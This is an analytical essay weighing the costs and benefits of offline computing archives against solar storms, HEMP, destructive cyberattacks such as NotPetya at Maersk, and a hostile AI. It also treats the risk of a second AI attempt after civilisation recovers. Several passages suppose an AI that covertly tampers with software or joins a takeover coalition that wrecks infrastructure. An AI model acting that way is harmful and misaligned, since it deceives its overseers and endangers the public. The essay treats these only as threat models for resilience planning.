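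Researchers disagree about how many unshielded machines would fail. Denkenberger and colleagues say that all of them would in the worst case. The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study the danger, warned that a blackout could last for months or years, but its own tests of small equipment had mixed results. When it exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses, the most serious effect on running cars was that three engines stopped and had to be restarted. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded that a single explosion could black out a region of several states but would probably ruin few large transformers. The utilities have a financial interest in that conclusion, because they would have to pay for much of the protection if the danger were greater.

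Evidence from real nuclear explosions is scarce and old. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, though most electrical equipment there kept working. But modern electronics run on much lower voltages, so they may be more fragile.

A kit of ordinary spare computers is very valuable if the most pessimistic view in this dispute is right, and nearly worthless otherwise. Suppose that a town has 10,000 computers and an archive holds twenty more. If half of the town's computers fail, 5,000 are left and the archive adds 0.4% to them. If 90% fail, it adds 2%. The archive triples the supply only if 99.9% fail, leaving ten.

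A funder worried mainly about HEMP would probably store different equipment. Laptops are common, and some would survive in basements and metal cabinets. Radios and the controllers that run water pumps are scarcer, and a town needs them sooner. Denkenberger and colleagues think many shortwave radio systems may already have shielding and shielded backup power, though they would like more. A hostile-AI archive could add a few controllers at modest expense, but someone would have to choose them for particular pumps and substations, so the general-purpose kit would become specific to one area.

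### NotPetya and Maersk

Destructive cyberattacks look like a better fit for a computing archive, because they damage software but leave most hardware intact. The best-documented case is the attack on the Danish shipping company Maersk in June 2017. The makers of the malware, NotPetya, designed it to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. It arrived in an automatic update to M.E.Doc, a program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine.

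Maersk had installed the patch for the best-known flaw that NotPetya exploited, but the malware could also spread by stealing login credentials. The day before it arrived, an administrator with control over the whole network had logged in to the server running M.E.Doc. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, recalled in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware stole this administrator's credentials first. It infected 55,000 computers and about 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops, more than half of the company's servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications. At the Copenhagen headquarters, 8 of 3,492 computers still worked.

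The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that recorded Maersk's users, computers and permissions. Staff couldn't restart the network without it. Maersk had several copies, but they were all online. Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief a year after the attack, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that NotPetya wiped out both the primary and the backup systems, which Maersk had never thought possible. The copies protected the company against a broken server, but not against an attack that reached all of them at once. Bodeau and colleagues distrust a mirrored standby for the same reason.

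One copy survived by luck, because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had taken the local directory server offline before the attack. (Many press accounts place the server in Ghana, but both executives say Lagos.) An administrator removed the hard drive, and a company jet went to fetch him and the drive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks thinks the drive saved up to four weeks.

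The rebuilding also needed many other things. Microsoft found a way to decrypt the infected computers, but only one at a time. Banks chose to install everything afresh instead, which he thinks saved another eight to ten days. Maersk's data backups were usable, because NotPetya hadn't infected the storage network, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people. Maersk couldn't find enough USB sticks in the shops to send the new installation to its offices, so its partners transmitted it over their own networks and staff copied it on to sticks locally. Employees coordinated much of this on WhatsApp.

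Accounts of Maersk's recovery time describe different stages. Powell says that restoring the directory took nine days. Maersk's chairman told the World Economic Forum that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as reported in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said that the job would normally take six months and that the company's volume fell by 20% while staff worked without computers, according to CIO Dive. Banks says full recovery took three months. The ten days presumably cover the basic installation but not the slower repairs that followed.

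The cost is less certain. In its *Interim report Q2 2017* (2017), Maersk expected a loss of $200 million to $300 million, and its annual report raised the lower figure to $250 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2025 Banks put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. He may have included later spending that the company didn't attribute to the attack, but the annual report is better evidence than a recollection eight years later.

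If someone had built a general computing archive before 2017, the only item in it that would clearly have helped Maersk was a large box of blank USB sticks. Maersk wouldn't have needed the archive's copy of an operating system, because Microsoft was unharmed and helping. Twenty spare computers would have made no difference to a company that had lost 49,000. To restart its network quickly, Maersk needed a copy of its directory, and no outside archive would have held a confidential record of the company's staff and machines.

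An ordinary offline backup would have been extremely valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that each week without a directory costs a company of this size $30 million, and that it has a 0.5% chance each year of losing every online copy. A disconnected copy that saves four weeks is then worth 0.005 × 4 × $30 million, or $600,000 a year. It should cost little to store, since the copy from Lagos fitted on a hard drive. Powell now calls offline backup the best thing a company can invest in. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, he also says companies should test that their backups work. The Lagos copy survived because a power cut happened to take it offline, which a company can't plan on.

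An archive might have mattered if NotPetya had spread further. Powell believes it damaged about 600 companies around the world, and when Banks rang Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that other companies had already called. If the attack had been many times larger, Deloitte and IBM couldn't have lent 10,000 people to each victim, and if it had wrecked Microsoft's own systems, a clean installer would have been hard to find. Even then, the archive's contents would have had to be chosen carefully, because an archive that collected M.E.Doc's official updates in the days before the attack would have stored the code that let NotPetya in.

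### The data that burned in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, when one caught fire. The fire and the shutdown that followed stopped 709 government systems, including postal services, mobile identity cards and the website for reserving crematoria. On 30 December, 95 days after the fire, the interior ministry announced that it had restored them all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

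The data permanently lost was on G-Drive, where officials stored their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. In BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, an official said that the other 95 destroyed systems had backup data but that G-Drive was too large to back up. Its size is hard to accept as the reason, because 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes, a common size, could have stored a full copy. Keeping the copy up to date would also have required staff and a fast connection, but Google and Microsoft do this for far larger collections.

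A computing archive would not have held the missing files, which were recent documents that existed nowhere else. An archive that an outsider fills every six months would never have had them. It might have contained a good file-storage program, but no one had lost the program. At Maersk the missing record was also specific to the organisation, although it was small and happened to survive elsewhere. Both cases suggest that after a destructive incident, people struggle most to replace what they produced themselves.

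Having backups didn't make the other systems quick to restore. None of the 96 systems that burned had standby servers, according to data from a lawmaker's office in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Officials had to find or buy machines, and they moved some services to a commercial cloud in another city. A staffed archive with its own power might have provided a little space, but hardly enough for hundreds of systems. The National Assembly later approved about 392 billion won, roughly $270 million, for emergency equipment, better disaster recovery and moving the ageing centre. That money goes to standby systems for specific services.

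### The wiping of Stryker in 2026

A more recent attack provides even less support for funding the archive. On 11 March 2026, hackers attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Its chief executive said they wiped 40,000 laptops, and ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. A group with links to Iran claimed to have erased more than 200,000 devices, but nobody appears to have confirmed that number. The company said in a filing on 9 April that its factories were fully operational again, MassDevice reported.

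An unnamed source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers used Intune, a Microsoft service for managing company computers, to order every connected device to erase itself. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) complicate this account slightly, because the company first said it believed no malware was involved, then revised that statement on 23 March. If the source is broadly right, genuine software did most of the damage by carrying out a genuine command, so proof that nobody had tampered with Intune would not have helped.

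Stryker's laptop hardware still worked, and Microsoft could still supply the software. The company had to regain control of its accounts and reinstall everything, and an archive would not have sped up either job. Offline copies of its settings might have helped, as might requiring two administrators to approve any mass erasure.

Other attacks in 2026 broke physical equipment. In May, hackers wiped office computers at an Israeli food plant and wrecked the compressors of its industrial freezers. Work stopped for over a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). French supermarkets lost food in October after hackers raised the temperature of their refrigerators. That attack eventually affected 700 sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026). The Israeli plant needed spare compressors, which no proposal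 for a computing archive includes.

### How people managed without their computers

In several of these cases, organisations kept their most important work going while their computers were still down. Maersk delivered 95% of its containers on time because, for four weeks, port authorities let it move goods first and file the customs papers later. South Korea's disease-control agency lost its national reporting system for a month, but within a day it set up a telephone line and commercial web forms. These recorded about 95% as many cases of the main notifiable diseases as the restored system eventually held. Hospitals in Mississippi kept their emergency departments open during a ransomware attack in February 2026, although they cancelled operations and went nine days without their systems.

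Chiu builds this into his advice for factories. He wants a company to work out the smallest set of trusted systems, staff and supplies it needs to safely resume some production, and to restore those first. The set always includes local knowledge, such as which supplier delivers what and who may sign off a batch. Because the plan depends on this knowledge, an outside archive could contain only a guide to making one.

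Improvisation depends on other systems still working. The Korean web forms worked because commercial clouds were running, and Maersk's employees could use WhatsApp because their phones and the mobile networks still worked. After a long blackout or an attack on the vendors, neither option would be available, and a small kit with its own power and a radio would be a sensible substitute.

### Which tiers would help, and against what

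The table gives a rough judgement of what each tier would add to existing backups and ordinary repair, assuming the archive is within reach and working.

| Hazard | Tier one: stored code and documents | Tier two: tested kit | Tier three: staffed facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, power back within days | None | Small | Small |
| Solar storm, many transformers ruined | Small, if printed | Small | Small |
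| HEMP | Small, if printed | Large if nearly all electronics fail, otherwise small | Large if nearly all electronics fail, otherwise small |
| Cyberattack, software vendors still working | None | None | Small |
| Cyberattack that also disables the vendors | Small | Large | Large |
| Data-centre fire | None | None | None |

Tier three has a "small" value in ordinary cyberattacks because its staff would have practised rebuilding and could help a hospital that had no specialists. The large values all depend on events that have never happened or have not happened for decades. Human attackers have never disabled the main software vendors for weeks, and nobody has set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962. A funder can include these values, but has to multiply each one by the small probability of the event.

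Most of the wider benefit therefore comes from ordinary offline backups, which each organisation has to make for itself, and from simple things such as solar panels, radios and printed instructions. These are cheaper than an archive designed for a hostile AI, and they don't need its most distinctive features, which are copies from before 2020 and compilers that people can rebuild from a tiny seed. Those features help people check whether an intelligent adversary has altered the software, which isn't a concern after a solar storm or a fire. For Maersk and Stryker, restoring their own accounts and settings on tens of thousands of machines was more urgent than checking for such tampering.

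The two purposes also conflict. A kit meant to survive a hostile AI should be sealed and kept in a secret location. A kit meant for blackouts should be in a clinic where the staff know how to use it. Once they connect it to a network in an emergency, it can't serve against a hostile AI, which is what its funder bought it for. A funder could buy both kinds, but would then be paying for two programmes and should count the benefits of each only once.

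## How much recovery matters for the long-run future

A funder may also care about people who will live centuries from now. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of people, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that anyone who accepts this view has a practical reason to ask whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild. On Parfit's view, an archive that slightly improved the prospects of the survivors' descendants could be worth a great deal.

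Rebuilding after a near-extinction mostly benefits people who would not otherwise have been born, and philosophers disagree about how much, if at all, that matters. Preventing a disaster helps people who are alive now, which is good on almost any moral view.

### Whether civilisation would recover anyway

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a disaster killed 99.9% of people and left about 8 million. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter of the book, says his own research also found permanent collapse unlikely.

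Luisa Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years if survivors had to start again as hunter-gatherers. She put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, but this accounts only for the risk that a natural disaster wipes people out first. It assumes that survivors would industrialise given enough time. Farming arose independently in several places, which suggests that survivors would develop it again, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Rodriguez published the work as an old draft, with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she also thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for millennia.

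*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the same question, is more pessimistic. It draws on research by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that technological progress depends on population, and it doubts that a small population would necessarily grow again. People have also used up the most accessible coal and oil, and the Scientific Revolution may have been luck.

If MacAskill is right, no archive could raise the chance of recovery by more than about five percentage points, so it would mostly affect how fast recovery happens. If the pessimists are right, there is more room to raise that chance, but a computing archive addresses none of the obstacles they describe, such as a lack of coal or a low birth rate.

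Even an archive's effect on the speed of recovery is doubtful after a very severe disaster. MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as one that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a century earlier without ending it. A century ago nobody had an electronic computer. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, fewer than 1% of an archive's machines would still work after a hundred years, so a kit of twenty would probably have none left working. Software on film might last, but people would have to reinvent the computer before they could run it.

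### The danger of developing AI twice

MacAskill expects people to recover from setbacks, but he also worries that recovering could mean facing the same danger twice. Suppose humanity survives the invention of superhuman AI, and a war or pandemic later destroys the AI systems and most of the knowledge behind them. After recovering, people would have to make the same dangerous invention again. He calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up the same hill.

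Let *x* be the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, during the first dangerous period. Let *y* be the probability of a catastrophic setback if humanity gets through that period. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

*x* + (1 − *x*)*yx*

The second term is the chance of surviving the first period, suffering a setback, and then failing at the second attempt. MacAskill sets *x* at about 17%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for all existential risks over the coming century, of which AI is the largest. If *y* is 10%, the second term is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the total risk rises from 17% to 18.4%. Allowing for any number of further setbacks raises it only to 18.5%.

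The second attempt might be more dangerous than the first. Survivors might have worse governments and fewer natural resources, although they might also be more careful. MacAskill suspects that today's society will handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, so a later society would probably do worse. If the risk were 5% on the first attempt and 20% on the second, and *y* were 10%, setbacks would add about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

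But surviving the first attempt is also evidence that the second will be safer. Perhaps alignment is either easy or practically impossible, and nobody yet knows which. If so, a society that succeeded once would know it was easy, and its descendants would very probably succeed too. The risk recurs only to the extent that the first success depended on luck, such as which company built the system first. If half of the 17% risk came from not knowing how hard alignment is and half from luck, the second risk would be about 9%, and setbacks would add roughly 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.4.

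The model applies to setbacks that happen after people have built advanced AI. MacAskill's examples include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and a failed AI takeover, in which people or friendly AI systems defeat a hostile coalition of AIs but the fighting wrecks power grids and other infrastructure. The failed takeover is an extreme version of the situation in which people regain control and might open an archive. It doesn't fit the model well, because an attempted takeover suggests that nobody had solved alignment. The survivors would have fewer successful research results to pass on, though an account of what went wrong could be very useful to whoever tried next.

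Even a ten-year setback might cause trouble if it destroyed every aligned system. Computing archives would be more useful then, since some of their machines would still work. But many of the researchers would still be alive, so there would be less need for a written record of what they knew.

### What an archive could take off the second risk

An archive that people open after a setback can't change *x* or *y*. It can only make the second attempt safer. If it lowers the second risk from *x*₂ to *x*₂′, the total risk falls by

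(1 − *x*)*y*(*x*₂ − *x*₂′)

With MacAskill's figures, lowering the second risk from 17% to 15% reduces the total by 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.02, or about 0.17 percentage points. A funder must then multiply this by the chance that the archive survives and somebody finds, understands and acts on it. If that chance is 20%, the gain is about 0.03 points, or one chance in 3,000 of preventing an existential catastrophe. At 2%, it is one in 30,000. Even 2% could be too high for an archive that has to last a century or more and then influence people who may not share its authors' language.

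One chance in 3,000 would still be worth a lot if the future were very long, which depends on whether danger eventually subsides. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, for ever. The expected number of centuries it survives is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. Saving it from one danger gains only a few centuries on average, because another soon follows. An archive has astronomical value only if people who get through the second attempt are much safer afterwards.

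The same money could go towards making the first attempt safer. With the figures above, cutting the first risk by one percentage point lowers the total by about 0.98 points, while cutting the second by one point lowers it by only 0.083. The archive is therefore the better use of the money only if it reduces the second risk at less than a twelfth of the cost per point of reducing the first. That is possible because a few boxes of paper are cheap, but the two-point reduction is an invented figure. No one has measured how much a stored document would help a society that didn't write it.

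A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* ranks the options in a similar order. The first priority is to prevent catastrophes, the second is to contain them, the third is to keep civilisation running through them, and the fourth is to recover from a collapse.

### Preserving what people know about alignment

An archive reduces the second risk only if it helps people make AI safe, and a store of operating systems doesn't do that. Someone could rebuild every program in a tier-two kit without learning anything about why a trained AI might pursue the wrong goal. The Arctic Code Vault would help little more, because its snapshot predates most of the work on aligning large language models.

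MacAskill thinks that most alignment knowledge would disappear in a collapse unless people made a special effort to save it. Nearly all of it is stored on digital media that decay without maintenance. Some of it, such as which training methods worked in practice and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour, isn't written down at all. Few researchers know these things, and a disaster that killed 90% to 99% of people would kill most of them. Farming skills are much more likely to survive because so many people have them.

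The "alignment backup kits" described earlier would address part of this problem. The proposal relies on a collection of alignment research that volunteers were already assembling to train language models. Some kits would also hold equipment for adding new work long after the collapse. The organisers would draw up a list of researchers to invite to the proposed havens. One reader thought saving the researchers mattered at least as much as saving their papers, because newcomers can't easily learn an expert's intuitions from text.

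MacAskill suggests storing the research on paper, microfilm or etched metal, which people can read with simple tools, and keeping copies in several places. Unlike a computing kit, this archive needs no spare processors or secret compilers, and a hostile AI's malware can't infect it, although an AI could have influenced the research before anyone printed it.

People might manage without such an archive. A recovering society would know that an earlier one had built extraordinary machines, and its historians and investors would have strong motives to find out how. The main ideas may also fit in a short book, so some record might survive by chance. And people might rediscover alignment methods along with AI, because some of today's methods, such as training a model by rewarding good answers, are closely related to the methods that make it capable.

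This last possibility matters most for the archive's value. If the methods that make AI safe also make it work, each society will discover them when it needs them, and storing them adds little. An archive is more useful if safety depends on something, such as a test for deception, that people can overlook and still build a powerful system. The stored method would also have to apply to the AI built in the second attempt, which might use a quite different design.

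### Restart manuals and more urgent needs

Survivors of a collapse would need food, clean water and medicine long before alignment research. Several proposals for restarting civilisation try to cover everything at once. One proposal is to send paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and the ten most important books to a hundred places that a disaster might spare, including New Zealand, nuclear submarines and an Antarctic base. Another is to also place industrial equipment and trained people in such places, because New Zealand imports much of its technology and could struggle to restart industry from an encyclopaedia.

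A third proposal would place recovery kits in libraries, museums and stations for use after a disaster that leaves only 10,000 to 100,000 people alive. Each kit would hold a hand-cranked generator, a radio, a map of other kits and a laptop with Wikipedia, textbooks and the source code of the Linux operating system. The designer suggested keeping looters out with a lock that stays shut while there is mains electricity, but an ordinary power cut would open it.

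Critics of the kits objected that rebuilding a society is not an engineering problem. For generations, they argued, survivors would care about feeding, healing and teaching their children. A population of 10,000 could use knowledge of post-1950 technology for little beyond understanding what they salvaged, since even running a railway takes a small civilisation.

This is a good objection to putting the Linux source code ahead of a guide to sanitation, but a weaker one to preserving alignment research. Nobody would need that research until people were close to building AI again, perhaps centuries later, and a printed volume can sit in the same box as a farming manual without taking anyone's time. Practical manuals may also add less than their urgency suggests, because the survivors will include farmers and nurses, and libraries are everywhere. The organiser of the EA Archive argues similarly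 that if a disaster spared only New Zealand, the country's libraries and laptops would preserve most general knowledge, so the material most at risk would be whatever was too specialised for anyone there to have kept. That doesn't include Linux, which runs on a vast number of machines, but it may well include alignment research.

### Whether an archive would hasten a second disaster

If AI caused the collapse, stored computing might help people build dangerous AI again sooner. An archive that preserved the software of the 2020s but not the reasons to fear it could make the second attempt more dangerous than it would be with no archive. In the formula above, *x*₂′ would then be larger than *x*₂, and the gain would be negative.

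The keepers can reduce this danger by storing research on alignment and a history of the disaster, but leaving out trained models and the code for training them. The separation is imperfect because a paper on controlling a model often explains how to build one. Survivors could also find some of the omitted material elsewhere. Still, the archive would probably do little in the long run to speed the return of advanced AI, because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of modern chips, and a copy of an operating system wouldn't enable people without chip plants to make them.

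Some people think a slow recovery would be safer. Alignment theory needs little more than researchers with time to think, whereas training large AI systems takes a great deal of capital, so a poorer world might make more progress on safety than on capability. Waiting also adds little natural risk. Rodriguez used a figure of about 1 in 870,000 for the chance that a natural disaster ends humanity in any given year, so a thousand-year delay would add only about a 0.1% chance of extinction. A collapse would still be undesirable, because it would kill billions of people and each extra century of recovery would leave more generations poor and sick.

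*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) gives a reason to rebuild quickly after a collapse. Once people have weapons that could destroy civilisation, they run some risk of using them every year until they reach safety, which Arepo equates with settling other star systems. If the annual risk is *r* and the dangerous period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Each collapse makes *N* longer, because earlier civilisations have used the most accessible fuels and ores. If the annual risk is 0.3% and the current period runs from 1945 to 2100, today's civilisation has about an 80% chance of surviving the years that remain. A successor that needed four times the full 155 years would have about a 16% chance. An archive that shortened this second period by 5% would raise its chance to about 17%.

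Arepo's argument supports faster progress only after the dangerous weapons exist. Under the formula, an extra five centuries with horses and windmills would make almost no difference to a society. The formula also spreads the danger evenly over the years, which may be reasonable for nuclear war. But if most of the danger comes when somebody first builds a superhuman AI, reaching that moment sooner doesn't make it safer, and people might use the extra time before it to prepare.

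## What an archive costs and whether the work is neglected

A funder has to weigh an archive's value, whether to people alive now or to their descendants, against its cost. The $4 million used so far was an assumption. A better estimate starts from what each tier contains and how often somebody tests it. Published figures exist for the Svalbard seed vault and for some contributions to Software Heritage, a large code archive. The other prices below are rough estimates. They cover twenty years in constant prices and assume that one member of staff costs $120,000 a year, including overheads.

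### Estimates for the three tiers

A useful tier-one archive can be small. About 2 terabytes should hold the source code, ready-to-run packages and manuals of a large version of Linux. Archival discs that hold 100 gigabytes cost roughly $20 each, so ten copies of twenty discs each cost $4,000, and drives to read them add $2,000. One person would need about three months to choose the software, check its fingerprints and write the discs, which costs $30,000. Ten deposit boxes at $100 a year each cost $20,000 over 20 years, bringing the total to $56,000. Adding a new snapshot every year, at $4,000 for discs and $5,000 for two weeks' work, would raise the 20-year total to about $227,000.

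Collecting everything is far more expensive. Software Heritage, which the French computing institute Inria launched in 2016, tries to preserve all public source code. Its *Activity Report 2025* lists about twenty staff, 25 sponsors and 421 million archived projects. The report gives the number of unique files as over 27 billion on one page and more than 56 billion on another. At $70,000 to $120,000 a person, salaries alone would cost $1.4 million to $2.4 million a year.

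The known contributions are consistent with an annual budget of that size. France's national research centre, CNRS, pledged €100,000 a year. If all 25 sponsors paid as much, they would provide €2.5 million a year, though some presumably pay less. A French open-science fund gave €300,000 for 2020 to 2022, according to Ouvrir la science's *Software Heritage*, and the Sloan Foundation (2025) made a project grant of $575,000. Even so, the organisation, which is ten years old and has UNESCO's support, has asked a new advisory board to help it find a lasting financial model. A much less famous archive can expect the same trouble finding one.

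A tier-two programme might place a hundred kits like the buried one described earlier. Each kit would contain twenty second-hand computers at $150 each ($3,000), a solar panel and battery ($1,200), and a radio, discs, printed instructions and a metal case ($1,800). That comes to $6,000 per kit, or $600,000 for all hundred. Engineers would first need perhaps two staff-years, or $240,000, to choose the software, make it work on those computers and write instructions that a stranger can follow.

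Upkeep costs much more than the equipment. If 5% of the computers fail each year, replacing them costs $3,000 per kit over twenty years, and a new battery halfway through costs $600. Nineteen more sets of discs cost $7,600. The largest cost per kit is a yearly visit by a technician, who starts the machines, builds a small program and replaces whatever has failed. At $800 for a day's work and travel, the visits cost $16,000 per kit, more than two and a half times the price of the kit. Storage space at $200 a year adds $4,000. The programme also needs someone half-time, at $60,000 a year, to prepare the snapshots and organise the visits.

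Tier two would cost about $5.2 million in total. This would fall to $2.8 million if volunteers housed and tested the kits for free and new discs went out every two years. It would rise to $14 million with two snapshots and two visits a year, at $1,500 per visit, and two full-time organisers. Paid visits also require a central list of sites, which creates the danger described earlier. Volunteers could work without a list, but the funder would then have to trust them to test the kits.

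The nearest physical comparison for a tier-three facility is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which keeps duplicates of the world's crop seeds in a mountain close to GitHub's film. Norway spent about 45 million kroner ($8.8 million at the time) to build the vault, which opened in 2008. Running it cost about 2.4 million kroner ($282,000) in 2019. Twenty years at that rate would cost 48 million kroner, slightly more than construction, even though the vault has no permanent staff and the seeds mainly have to stay cold and dry. Norway also had to waterproof the entrance tunnel after water got in during 2016.

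Keeping one person at a computing site at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. Salaries for them and five engineers come to $1.2 million a year. Two rehearsals a year, each bringing in thirty outside technicians for a week at $4,000 per person, cost $240,000. Electricity and maintenance might cost $200,000 a year, converting an existing building $3 million, computers and network equipment $500,000, and their replacements another $500,000. The total over twenty years is about $37 million. Halving the staff and the rehearsals would reduce it to $22 million, while doubling the staff and constructing a new building for $15 million instead of converting one would raise it to $73 million.

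| Cost over twenty years | Tier one: ten sealed copies | Tier two: a hundred kits | Tier three: one staffed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and first equipment | $6,000 | $0.60m | $3.5m |
| Choosing software and design | $30,000 | $0.24m | Within staff |
| Space, power and maintenance | $20,000 | $0.40m | $4.0m |
| Replacements and new snapshots | None | $1.12m | $0.5m |
| Staff, tests and rehearsals | None | $2.80m | $28.8m |
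| Total | $56,000 | $5.2m | $36.8m |
| Share for the two rows above the total | 0% | 76% | 80% |

The funder of an archive above the first tier therefore pays mostly for upkeep and testing. A sealed tier-one archive avoids that expense only because nobody checks whether it still works.

A funder who can invest the money for later years until it is needed can set aside less at the start. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, paying $1 a year for twenty years costs (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰)/0.03, or about $14.88 today. The tier-two programme spends $840,000 at the start and about $216,000 a year afterwards, so it would need roughly $4.1 million at the start. That is close to the $4 million assumed earlier, so the break-even figures based on it don't need to change. But if a donor gave only the first $840,000, the programme would produce a hundred kits that, ten years later, nobody could vouch for.

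### The case that the first money would go far

These are small sums next to what a country spends on cybersecurity, and supporters of archives can add that almost nobody else is spending money on protection against a hostile AI. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the best opportunities, leaving worse ones for those who come later.

A simple model shows how much neglect can matter. Suppose the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, *F*, so that the next dollar is worth *k*/*F*, where *k* measures how good the field's opportunities are. If donors spend $200,000 a year on computing archives and $200 million on another kind of resilience, the next dollar does more good in archives if their *k* is more than a thousandth of the other field's.

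The two spending figures are invented, and actual spending on archives is hard to establish. None of the archives described so far was built to withstand a hostile AI, but a company or private donor who had buried suitable kits would have good reason to keep it secret.

The model also overstates the value of the first donation. It uses a logarithmic curve, on which the earliest dollars are the most valuable, but the first $240,000 of the tier-two programme pays for design work and produces no kits. Someone who gave $50,000 and found no partners might achieve nothing, unless the money went to a tier-one archive.

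### Whether funders have stayed away for good reason

The field may be empty because funders considered the idea and thought it was poor. In that case, *k* in the model would be small. The earlier analysis partly supports this view, since an archive cannot help against a superintelligence with its own industry and adds little after an ordinary cyberattack. That leaves a middle range of disasters whose probability nobody can estimate well, and a careful funder might reasonably look for something more certain.

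But people also underfund good security work because its benefits are hard to see. "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses," Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives, said at a December 2026 panel, MeriTalk reported. Politicians like voters to see what they have paid for, and nobody can see a secure network. Old computers that may never leave a basement are no easier to show voters.

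GitHub's Arctic vault attracted the opposite complaint. In LinuxInsider's *GitHub Aims to Make Open Source Code Apocalypse-Proof in Arctic Vault*, Phil Strazzulla, the founder of a software-review company, called it almost certainly a public relations exercise. He thought GitHub had weighed the cost against the press coverage, though he gave no figures for either. He also argued that servers around the world already hold the code, so the vault would be useful only if civilisation was essentially wiped out. His argument overlooks disasters in which the other copies survive but nobody can trust them.

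Others in the same article had more practical doubts. Charles King, an industry analyst, said survivors would have to find the vault, get into it, decode the instructions, start a power supply, get computers running and learn to program. He thought they would be less likely to succeed the longer the reels lay there. Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI company Skymind, found the plan both useful and wasteful. He wanted GitHub to discard the many bad projects and include some model hardware, which would have moved the vault towards tier two.

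GitHub argues that the vault has practical value because people may someday need lost software, much as people hunted for old Saturn V rocket blueprints after the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The company put the reels in a 1,400-kilogram steel vault etched with AI-generated art because it worried less about the film decaying than about people ceasing to care for it. For the archive to last a thousand years, it has to look important even to people who have never heard of GitHub.

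Publicity can therefore help preservation, and a company may want both. But it is much less suitable for a hostile-AI archive, which depends on secret locations. Sponsors would also get little attention for the technician's yearly visit, so the work that does most to keep an archive usable is probably the hardest to get a company to sponsor. That difficulty is a better sign of neglect than the absence of buried kits.

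### Similar work under other names

People who never mention hostile AI may already be funding much of what an archive would do. The closest match is CI Fortify, which Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency published in October 2025 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). It gives operators of critical infrastructure recommendations on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations.

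The agency wants operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while providing essential services. It also wants them to be able to rebuild those systems completely, even when the usual backups are missing or malicious activity has made them untrustworthy. Operators should therefore keep offline, tested, known-good backups of firmware (the software built into devices), settings and procedures. They should also work out which spare equipment they need and put it in place in advance.

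That is nearly a tier-two computing archive for a single company. The agency was thinking of criminals and hackers working for foreign states, but a hostile AI would call for much the same preparations. Three months of independent operation would be especially useful if governments shut down the internet to contain an AI, as in the cases Vermeer examined. A water company that could manage it would keep pumping while others were still looking for installation files.

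Other governments are doing similar work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating systems, lists parallel programmes in the United States, Britain and Canada. CISA and its partners said in July 2026 that physical isolation helps defenders contain attacks and rebuild compromised systems, according to Cyber Daily. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the things making attackers more dangerous.

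All this is advice that operators still have to act on. The Australian agency expects that some will struggle at first to isolate their systems completely, because automated processes cross between networks and staff would have to do that work by hand. The published recommendations also don't show how many companies have a tested offline backup.

American plans for the worst cyberattacks have less to do with an archive than the headlines suggest. According to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Newsweek reported in late November 2026 that the United States had plans for a "Black" attack. Black is the highest of six severity levels, which SecurityWeek describes as an imminent threat to critical infrastructure services on a wide scale. The government had already published the plan in 2016, and CISA issued a draft update for public comment in December 2024.

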